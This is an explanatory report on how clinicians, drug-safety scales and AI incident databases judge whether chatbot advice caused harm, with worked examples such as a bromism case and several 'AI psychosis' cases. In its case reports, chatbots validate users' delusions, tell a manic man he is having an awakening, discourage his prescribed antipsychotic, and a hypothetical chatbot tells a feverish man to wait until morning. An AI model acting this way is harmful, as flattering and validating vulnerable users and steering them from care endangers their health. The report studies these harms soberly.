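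The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. Those who knew the patient had done badly gave an average estimate of 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent among those who did not know the outcome. Neither bias appeared in a headache case where the care was excellent, so knowing the outcome may affect judgements most when the care is open to criticism.

Kobewka and colleagues expect hindsight bias to inflate the number of deaths that reviewers call preventable, because reviewers who know that a patient died may be too quick to blame an error. Hindsight bias could also lower that number, because a reviewer who comes to see a death as likely may conclude that it was likely whatever the staff did.

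### Reviewing a death after AI advice

Hospital reviewers mainly judge the outcome link, because staff largely control what treatment a patient receives. A company could adapt this method to the man with the fever, but its reviewers would also have to judge the behavioural link, and doctors have no special expertise in whether he would have called a taxi.

Asking reviewers for a probability for each link, instead of a single yes or no, would therefore help. A reviewer who thinks that the man would probably have gone to hospital without the advice, and that prompt care would then probably have saved him, may conclude that the advice probably killed him. But if "probably" means 60 per cent each time, the chance that both are true is 36 per cent.

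The company can hide the outcome for part of the review. Some doctors could see only the symptoms he typed and estimate his risk of dying if he got prompt care and if he waited until morning. Others could read the conversation, mixed in with similar ones that ended well, and rate the chatbot's answer. A final panel would read his medical records and estimate the chance that prompt care would have saved him. That panel has to know that he died, because it needs the tests from his last day, which may show how far the infection had advanced by eleven o'clock.

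The final panel can check its rating against the blinded estimates. If those estimates match the earlier rates of 8 and 20 per cent, the minimum for similar people is again 60 per cent. A panel that puts the figure at 20 per cent for this man should be able to point to something in his records that explains the difference. The panel should also estimate separately how long he would have lived with prompt care. That could be decades for a man in his forties with no other serious illness, but it might be weeks for someone with advanced cancer.

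Each reviewer should write down a rating before discussing the case, because the formula for averaging assumes that the reviews are independent. The company should keep the individual ratings too, since an average of 45 could come from a panel split evenly between 10 and 80.

Having a dozen doctors review every death would be expensive. Three reviews with a reliability of 0.25 each have a combined reliability of 0.5, which may be good enough for choosing cases to investigate further but is a weak basis for telling a family that a chatbot's advice killed their relative. British hospitals, which have a legal duty to be open with families about mistakes, already face this problem. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, published by St Emlyn's, quotes two researchers who predict that hindsight bias will lead hospitals to tell some families that an error killed their relative when it did not.

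## Can the grading scales used for drug side effects be applied to AI advice?

Doctors who rate whether a hospital death was preventable rely mainly on their overall judgement. Drug safety specialists face a similar difficulty when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. They grade these cases on standard scales, and some psychiatrists want a system like this for people who come to harm after using chatbots.

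### How the scales work

The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish body that collects reports of side effects from around the world. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) lists the system's six categories. Assessors use their overall judgement to call a drug's role certain, probable, possible or unlikely. They can also mark a case as conditional while they look for more information, or as unassessable. Broadly, a drug's role is probable if other explanations are unlikely, and only possible if an illness or another drug could also explain what happened.

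The other standard tool is a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in 1981. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, lists the questionnaire's ten questions and their points. An answer of "Do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
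| 2. Did the reaction appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it without the drug? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
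| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted in a similar way to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug's role definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

Question 1 is about general causation, and most of the others are about the individual patient. A reaction that began before the first dose had another cause, so timing can rule a drug out, but it proves little by itself. Questions 3 and 4 come closest to the but-for test because they compare the same person with and without the drug. Many illnesses get better by themselves, so improvement after stopping the drug scores only one point, while a reaction that returns when the drug is given again scores two. Question 5 is about whether the patient might have fallen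 ill anyway. A yes to question 10 confirms only that the reaction happened.

### How far assessors agree

Naranjo's group tested the questionnaire on 63 suspected reactions. Doctors and pharmacists who judged these cases without it had kappas of only 0.21 to 0.40. With the questionnaire, kappa was 0.64 to 0.71, according to LiverTox. Later users have sometimes agreed much less often. Two reviewers who applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries in Spain agreed in 45 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.17. When they used a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed in 72 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.71.

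More explicit questions do not always improve agreement between assessors. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors grade 48 suspected reactions from South African hospitals. For each case, two assessors used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for the WHO-UMC categories and 0.27 for the flowchart. The assessors disagreed most about how likely it was that an underlying disease explained the event, which is also the main dispute in many cases about AI advice. They were also unsure how to use the flowchart when the patient had died.

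Seven of the Liverpool tool's developers had agreed somewhat better when they graded 37 published cases, with a kappa of 0.43 (*Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*). In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) compared ten scales on 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital and concluded that the choice of scale can also change the grade.

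### Grading two published cases

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. He had decided to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. Too much bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The man recovered during three weeks in hospital.

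The second case comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had lost a lot of sleep while on call and was taking a prescribed stimulant. In her chat log, ChatGPT encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on an antipsychotic. Her psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she went back to ChatGPT, and within three months her delusions returned.

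The table applies Naranjo's questions to both cases. The man's case needs two columns, one for each link.

| Question | Bromide made him ill | ChatGPT led him to take bromide | ChatGPT caused her psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Improvement on stopping | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Return on re-exposure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Other causes | 0 | −1 | −1 |
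| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic level | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Similar reaction before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **6 (probable)** | **2 (possible)** | **2 (possible)** |

The outcome link in the man's case is strong. His blood bromide level was more than 230 times the upper limit of normal, and he stayed well without antipsychotics for at least two weeks after leaving hospital. He was also short of vitamin B12, which can itself cause psychosis, so a strict assessor might answer "yes" to question 5 and reduce the total to 5. A more generous assessor might decide that the blood test made other explanations implausible, which would raise the total to 8. LiverTox's instructions also allow a "yes" to question 4 if the link is already well known and re-exposure would be unethical, which would raise the 8 to 10. All of these totals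 count as at least "probable".

The behavioural link is weaker because the doctors never saw the conversation. The man said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought the answer had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. Their test makes his account plausible, but it can't show what he asked, what warning he received, or whether he would have found bromide on a website if ChatGPT had not mentioned it. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which don't address either link (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). A single score for the whole case would hide the difference in strength between the two links, because the blood test would add a point without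 showing anything about the conversation.

The woman's relapse resembles a return on re-exposure, and answering "yes" to questions 3 and 4 would raise her total from 2 to 5, or "probable". But she had recovered on an antipsychotic, and before the relapse she had stopped taking it, restarted the stimulant and slept badly while travelling. She was also now using a different model, GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

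The timing is also uncertain. Early in her use of ChatGPT, the woman was already asking about an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". If that was a first symptom, the answer to question 2 is "do not know" and her total falls to 0, which is "doubtful". Reasonable assessors could therefore put her case in any of three categories.

LiverTox instructs users to score each suspected drug separately and treat the highest-scoring one as the cause. Her stimulant would probably score one point higher than ChatGPT because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. This is a poor way to choose between causes that may have acted together. Under the but-for test, both could be causes if removing either one alone would have kept her well.

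Pierre and colleagues rely more on the chat log, which convinced them that ChatGPT had helped her first delusions form. The log is the best evidence in the case, but Naranjo's scale has no question about it. It is better evidence of what she came to believe than of whether she would have become psychotic without ChatGPT, since sleep loss and a stimulant might have produced a different delusion.

Similar doubts remained in a London case despite a full chat log. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. He slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length to ChatGPT, which told him he was having an awakening, not a manic episode. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and cannot say how much the chatbot contributed,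 if anything.

There is better evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. But he accepted the drug once admitted, so the refusal may have done little harm. Another AI model later answered the same prompt by telling him to see a doctor. That answer is a useful baseline, but he says he was ignoring his doctors at the time and might have ignored that advice too.

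### What larger studies of AI psychosis add

Clinicians and journalists often use "AI psychosis" to mean delusions that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for it in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched for words related to AI in notes on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard chance matches.

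That left 73 patients. The raters judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent of everyone in the search. They then assigned each of these patients to one of four roles from an earlier typology, except for one who fitted none of them. Each role implies something different about what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Role of the chatbot | Patients | Without the chatbot |
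|---|---|---|
| Catalyst: sets off new symptoms in a healthy person | 3 | No psychosis, at least at that time |
| Amplifier: worsens existing symptoms by validating them | 18 | A milder illness |
| Coauthor: develops a harmful story with the user | 0 | A different or less elaborate delusion |
| Object: becomes what the delusion is about | 6 | Perhaps the same illness with another theme |

The roles describe how a chatbot might have contributed, but not how likely it is to have done so. The raters had already decided that chatbot use had made each patient worse, and Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. The search also depended on what doctors wrote down, so it would have missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Doctors may ask more often when someone has just become ill, which could partly explain why 61 per cent of the 28 patients were in their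 first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 185 reports of suspected harm from chatbots, which a support group had collected from users, relatives and friends. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report. They agreed fairly well on whether the person had lost sleep (kappa 0.80) or been hospitalized (0.74). They agreed less on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (0.44) and whether the person had developed a new mental illness (0.35), which bear more closely on whether the chatbot caused the harm. Morrin and colleagues say that unverified reports from people who chose to come forward cannot support conclusions about cause.

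Experiments so far have measured things other than whether AI advice causes harm. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no overall difference to their psychosocial outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated conversations based on old Reddit posts and measured language related to delusions, not anyone's beliefs or health.

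Reviews of the subject are therefore cautious. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that chatbots can feed delusions by copying a user's language, personalising their replies and agreeing too readily, but present this as a hypothesis to test. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call the concept provisional. They cite a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients with harmful effects from chatbot use, but think it equally plausible that vulnerability to mental illness leads people to use chatbots heavily.

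The evidence for AI psychosis, then, does not yet earn a point under Naranjo's first question, though the number of publications can give a different impression. The numbered list of "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, for example, includes an expert commentary and a review article.

### Where AI advice differs from a drug

Early illness can lead to heavy chatbot use, which makes the timing question unreliable. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk at three in the morning, when chatbots are available but most people are asleep. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are developing psychosis, and half of them start using chatbots heavily because of it, while a tenth of everyone else uses them heavily for other reasons. Then 50 of the 1,040 heavy users become psychotic, as do 50 of the other 8,960 people. Heavy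 users have more than eight times the risk, even though the chatbots have harmed nobody. This confounding would easily satisfy a careless version of the doubled-risk rule.

Chatbot use is also so common that timing would be weak evidence even without this problem. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, starting three months earlier. She would score two points for timing, but so would almost anyone who had used a chatbot before falling ill.

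Doctors can measure the dose of a drug, but it is unclear what the dose of a conversation is. Length is a poor measure, because ten hours of help with spreadsheets may be harmless, while one sentence telling a man that his fever can wait may kill him. In long conversations, the harm may also have no clear starting point. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting towards delusions over days or weeks. Even one bad answer may have lasting effects. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that delusional content persisted mainly because chatbots stayed consistent with what they had already written.

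The content of AI advice also differs from user to user. Patients who take the same pill receive the same chemical, so a report about one is evidence about the others, but a chatbot may give two users opposite advice, and a new version may answer both of them differently. Earlier reports about a chatbot are therefore useful only if they concern similar advice to someone in a similar situation.

It would be unethical to repeat the conversation with a recovered patient to see whether the delusions return. Doctors seldom re-expose patients to a dangerous drug either, but they can often measure the drug in the blood. Researchers can put the same questions to the same version of the chatbot many times to test how often it gives a harmful answer, but this doesn't test how the answer affects the person who reads it.

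The scales also fit badly when advice does harm by delaying treatment. The man with the fever already had sepsis when he asked the chatbot, so the timing question lowers the score if the "reaction" is sepsis and raises it if the reaction is death. If the reaction is death, waiting until morning scores one point for earlier reports, two for timing and one for objective evidence, and loses one because sepsis can kill despite prompt care. The total is 3, or "possible". It would also be 3 if he had already been confused when he asked, but the minimum probability that waiting killed him would then be 25 per cent instead of 60, so the points cannot be converted into probabilities.

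### What a scale for AI advice would need

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes the term "digital adverse event" for an unintended negative outcome, such as a delusion or emotional dependence, that is "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system. The term does not assume that the system caused the outcome. Reporters would classify each event by type of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features. The paper calls the systematic collection of such reports "digital psychopathovigilance", after pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety.

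A broad definition works for collecting reports, provided that nobody later treats the total as a count of harms that AI caused. Drug safety works similarly. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a possible new side effect usually takes more than one report, and the centre's staff then judge the reports together. Some trials of AI advice already keep records as drug trials do. The protocol for *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a trial with surgical patients, requires staff to record events such as a delayed visit to a doctor and to assess whether the AI system caused them.

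To grade individual cases, a scale would have to treat the two links separately and state the baseline first. It could use items like these:

| Link | Item | What would strengthen the link |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The conversation | A complete log contains the advice and any warnings |
| Behavioural | Earlier plans | The person had intended to do something else |
| Behavioural | Match and timing | The person soon did what the advice specifically recommended |
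| Behavioural | Other influences | No doctor, relative or website had suggested the same thing |
| Outcome | Known mechanism | Good evidence shows that the action can cause this harm |
| Outcome | First symptoms | The illness began after the action, or was still treatable at that point |
| Outcome | Other causes | Doctors have looked for drugs, sleep loss and other illness |
| Outcome | Physical evidence | A blood test or scan supports the suspected cause |

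In cases of psychosis, the conversation itself may cause the harm, so the "action" in the last four rows would be continued use of the chatbot. Assessors would need to date the first symptoms using messages, relatives' accounts and medical notes, and check whether use increased before or after those symptoms appeared.

The overall grade can be no higher than the weaker of the two grades, and they should not be added together, because advice made the difference only if both links hold. Missing evidence also needs its own category. A case with ten answers of "do not know" scores 0 on Naranjo's scale, and under LiverTox's key that score means the reaction was probably due to something other than the drug. The WHO-UMC category "unassessable" is more accurate for such a case.

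Attaching points to these items would be premature. The Spanish liver study suggests that a scale made for one kind of harm can greatly improve agreement between assessors, but the South African study suggests that a detailed set of questions can also reduce it. Developers of a scale would have to give the same cases to several assessors who had no part in designing it. They could start with the bromide case. Most assessors should rate its outcome link at least probable and its behavioural link possible, or unassessable if they don't have the chat log.

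## How do AI incident databases decide that an AI system was a cause?

Grading a single case on such a scale takes chat logs and medical notes. The people who run public databases of AI incidents usually have only news articles and court filings, and they need rules they can apply to thousands of events. Suppose a newspaper reports the death of the man with the fever. His sister has shown the reporter the conversation on his phone, and she says he stayed at home because of it. Whether his death is recorded as a harm caused by AI depends partly on which database the report is submitted to.

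### Recording an allegation

The AI Incident Database would almost certainly accept the case. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, the AI system must have played an important part, but it "need not be the sole or dominant cause". For chatbots, editors look for signs such as repeated harmful conversations, psychological injury or someone relying on an answer, and the sister's account describes such reliance.

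The guide's but-for question is whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system, which is a stricter test. With "no AI" as the baseline, the advice accounts for only 30 to 50 per cent of deaths like his, so an editor who applied the question literally would probably leave his death out. But editors rarely have such figures. In most cases, according to the AI Incident Database's definitions page, the decision depends on whether someone alleges that the event meets the stricter criteria for an incident.

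The guide also words the question in two ways, which can lead to different decisions when nobody can tell what would have happened without the system. The checklist at the front lets editors proceed only if the harm probably would not have occurred without the system, while the full version excludes a case only if the harm probably would have occurred anyway. For the confused patient who cancelled his taxi, the probability that the delay caused his death is between 25 and 92 per cent. An editor can't say whether he would probably have lived or died without the delay, so his case fails the checklist but isn't excluded by the full version. Editors are meant to use the full version when attribution is contested, which favours including his case.

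Editors also record near harm, where something outside the system prevented the injury. This case would qualify if the sister had visited at midnight and driven her brother to hospital in time. It usually would not qualify if the chatbot had corrected itself a minute later, because a built-in safeguard would have prevented the injury.

Editors show doubt about causation in the incident's title. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep those words after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. They drop the words when a court or regulator has made a formal finding.

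### Two tests from one research centre

Between June 2022 and June 2024, before most of the chatbot lawsuits, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied its own taxonomy of harms to entries in the AI Incident Database. Two annotators independently classified each incident and judged, among other things, whether the technology could be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, "yes" means that the technology's behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, which "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". "No" means that the behaviour cannot be linked to the harm, and "maybe" means that the link is unclear.

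"May not" is a weak requirement. An annotator could reasonably mark "yes" even if a better answer had only a 10 per cent chance of saving the man. The annotator also compares the outcome with what might have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently, rather than if he had not used it. If the ten o'clock text were found, it would defeat the claim that he would have avoided harm without the chatbot. But a firm instruction to go to hospital might still have changed his mind, so the annotator could keep the "yes".

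CSET's own definition of AI harm is much stricter. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a clear chain of events and a harm that "would not have occurred without the behavior of the AI". The man's death could therefore get a "yes" from the annotators without meeting this definition. Anyone who counts the "yes" marks as harms that AI caused is using the weaker test.

Many entries in the database do not meet the full definition. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* count incidents by sector. Adding up the sectors gives 268 entries, of which 174 (65 per cent) met the definition, but this total counts some incidents more than once because they appear under more than one sector. In health and social work, 7 of 15 entries met the definition. The remaining 35 per cent across all sectors did not all have a doubtful causal link, since some failed for other reasons,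 such as having no identifiable victim.

### Labels based on news coverage

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies on language models instead of editors. It counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for the serious incidents that companies must report. The OECD's definition has no baseline. "Indirectly" could cover the man's death, since the chatbot's answer harmed him only through his own decision to stay in bed.

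The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the labelling process. Software groups news articles into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI each day. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, as hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, or as unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label for the event. If two of three articles about the man's death discussed only the dangers of asking chatbots about symptoms, the monitor could label his death a hazard. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

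The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage may become a separate entry. If an inquest in the spring revealed the ten o'clock text, the original label would probably stay the same, and the man might appear in the monitor twice.

Another public repository is AIAAIC, which stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. There can be a controversy before anyone has settled what caused the harm, so a public argument over the man's death would probably be enough for an entry. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) proposes categories for sorting such records by harm, which the researchers refined by having members of the public try them out. Sorting by type of harm is useful, but it doesn't show whether the advice caused his death, which would be classed as "physical injury" either way.

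### Rating severity without rating causation

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to rate how serious the harm was. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including physical and psychological harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains that the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Neither step estimates how likely it is that the AI system caused the harm. The tool's "confidence" rating covers only whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident. A detailed article about a death that a chatbot probably didn't cause could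 therefore get high ratings for both severity and confidence.

The tracker also has a "causal taxonomy", which records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. The AI Incident Database's description of the first field refers to whoever "is presented as the main cause". Unlike the guide's question, this field depends on how reports present the cause, and it singles out a main one, although the chatbot, the infection and the man's own choice could all pass the but-for test.

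The table applies the written rules to the man's death, first with only the sister's account and then with the ten o'clock text.

| Rule | Baseline | Strength of link required | Sister's account only | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database guide | No output, or a missing warning supplied | Without the system, the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way | Incident, worded as an allegation | Probably excluded, unless the complaint is a missing warning |
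| CSET's annotation question | The system behaves differently | The harm might not have happened | Yes | Yes, if a firmer answer might have moved him |
| CSET's definition of AI harm | The system's behaviour is removed | The harm would not have happened | Not shown | Not met |
| OECD monitor | None stated | AI led to the harm directly or indirectly | Incident | Incident, perhaps with a second entry |
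| MIT causal taxonomy | None stated | Reports present AI as the main cause | AI, unintentional, after release | AI or human, depending on the reports |

### How the rules work on recorded cases

In December 2025 the OECD's monitor created an entry called *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*. It treats dozens of patients, several deaths and a murder as one incident. The entry lists more than thirty articles, many in Chinese or Serbian, and at least six of the headlines credit the same Wall Street Journal story. Because the monitor uses the most common label among an entry's articles, a newspaper story that many outlets repeat is counted many times.

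The language model's explanations often make stronger causal claims than the headlines. One Chinese headline reported that chatbots might be linked to mental illness, but the explanation refers to "direct or indirect causation". Another article apparently concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Its explanation calls ChatGPT's part in their deaths "pivotal" and cites lawsuits as further support for the label, although no court had ruled on causation. The AI Incident Database's rules would require an editor to write "allegedly".

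The model also labelled some irrelevant articles as background information, including a report about a job opening at OpenAI and a guide to connecting apps to ChatGPT. Both still appear in an entry about suicide and psychosis.

In a second case, researchers coded a death without deciding what caused it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 incidents involving children, including Sewell Setzer's death after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. They recorded the harm as loss of life and the main failure as over-reliance or misleadingly humanlike design. They add that the service lacked a way to direct him to crisis support. Jiao and colleagues say that pairing a harm with a failure asserts only a documented association, so these codes don't establish that the design caused his death. The AI Incident Database's editors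 would keep "allegedly" in their account of the case even after the settlement with his family, unless the company admitted the claim.

Bad legal drafting by an AI is easier to record because the document that used the AI's output is often on file. In their model title for one incident, Atherton and McGregor state, without "allegedly", that a bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". Anyone can check the motion. The title doesn't cover whether the errors harmed anyone, which would be harder to establish.

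### What the news reports leave out

All of these databases depend heavily on journalism, and journalists rarely report what a coder would need to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) reviewed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases, in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. Suicide was the most common outcome. For 61 of the articles, they recorded how the journalist described the causal link and what evidence the article mainly relied on.

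| Wording | Articles | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | 33 | 23 chat logs or screenshots, 6 lawsuits, 2 family testimony, 2 other or unknown |
| Contributed to | 14 | 9 chat logs or screenshots, 3 several sources, 1 lawsuit, 1 other or unknown |
| Caused | 5 | 2 family testimony, 1 chat logs or screenshots, 2 other or unknown |
| Associated with | 2 | 1 family testimony, 1 several sources |
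| Unclear or implicit | 7 | 3 family testimony, 1 chat logs or screenshots, 1 police or medical records, 2 other or unknown |

Most of the journalists chose their verbs carefully, but five articles used "caused" without relying mainly on police or medical records. The only article that did rely mainly on them made no clear causal claim.

Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. In 38, the person's mental health history was unknown or missing, though that history is some of the most important evidence when the baseline is "no AI". A coder working from such an article can learn that a family blames a chatbot, and perhaps what the chatbot wrote, but has little basis for judging what would have happened without it.

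Chung and colleagues searched only for articles in English and French and did not try to verify any of the cases. Their review therefore describes the allegations that databases receive but can't show how many are true.

### How far coders agree

Jiao and colleagues had two people code incidents independently, and measured agreement on a random sample of 150 before the coders settled their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Researchers conventionally draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, so the team calls its findings about failures provisional. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a report described a plausible worst case rather than a confirmed harm.

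These figures are better than those for hospital reviewers who rated whether a death was preventable, but the coders had an easier task. Two people can agree that a death belongs under "loss of life" without knowing whether the chatbot caused it. The sample also depends on its sources' rules. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

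Severity is harder to agree on. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the harm in ten incidents using only the reports. Their agreement was 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This supports using a model for routine sorting, since it is far cheaper, but the reviewers agreed so little that matching their level of agreement doesn't show that a model's ratings are accurate. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly a fifth of incidents.

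### Twelve entries, ten thousand harms

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count can be badly misleading. They wanted to count conversations in which an American user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many harms each represented.

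For 2024 it found two entries, each about one person's suicide, and counted two harms. For 2025 it found 12 entries and counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The other three were composite entries, and two of these accounted for almost all the harms counted for 2025. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to be designed to promote various harms.

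Neither of those two entries counts people whom a chatbot harmed, so the 2025 figure is not a number of injuries caused by AI. A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may have felt that way before opening the app, and may have received a good reply. The research question was not about but-for harm either, since a chatbot can respond badly to someone who then comes to no harm.

A similar search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They suspect that the four-day limit splits single incidents into several entries, because newspapers often return to a story months later.

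Databases also miss many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, connect it with AI, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it, and then the report must reach the database and fall within its scope. When AI advice causes harm, people can easily fail to connect the harm with AI. If the man's sister had never unlocked his phone, his death would have looked like an ordinary case of sepsis.

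A count can therefore include deaths that the advice didn't cause and still be lower than the number it did cause. The chatbot's advice caused between 60 and 100 of the 200 deaths among the 1,000 people who received it. Suppose that 20 of the families find the conversation and speak to a newspaper, and that their cases are typical. The database gains 20 entries, far fewer than the number of deaths the advice caused, and the advice caused only 6 to 10 of the deaths in those entries. If twice as many families found the conversations the next year, the count would double even if the chatbot were no more dangerous. Growth in the number of users would have a similar effect, which is why Mengesha and colleagues estimate use separately from harm.

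### Why editors keep the threshold low

The AI Incident Database exists to make incidents less likely to recur, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). A low threshold for including incidents suits that purpose. If a chatbot told a feverish man to wait and he died, an engineer who reads the report can test the current version right away, without knowing whether different advice would have saved him. If editors waited for an inquest, other people might receive the same advice in the meantime. Atherton and McGregor warn against setting the threshold so high that only severe injuries qualify. They also tell researchers not to treat an incident title as a finding of causation or compare the safety of products by counting incidents without measuring how much people use them.

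Mengesha and colleagues add that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This holds in the example above, since 20 is well below 60. It would not hold for a rare but widely publicized harm. If the advice had caused only five deaths and 20 families had gone to the newspapers, the count would be four times the true number.

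The low threshold causes trouble when people reuse the data, because a total doesn't show which entries had "allegedly" in their titles. The guide lets editors explain disputed points in a free-text note, but a researcher can't easily sort thousands of incidents by their notes.

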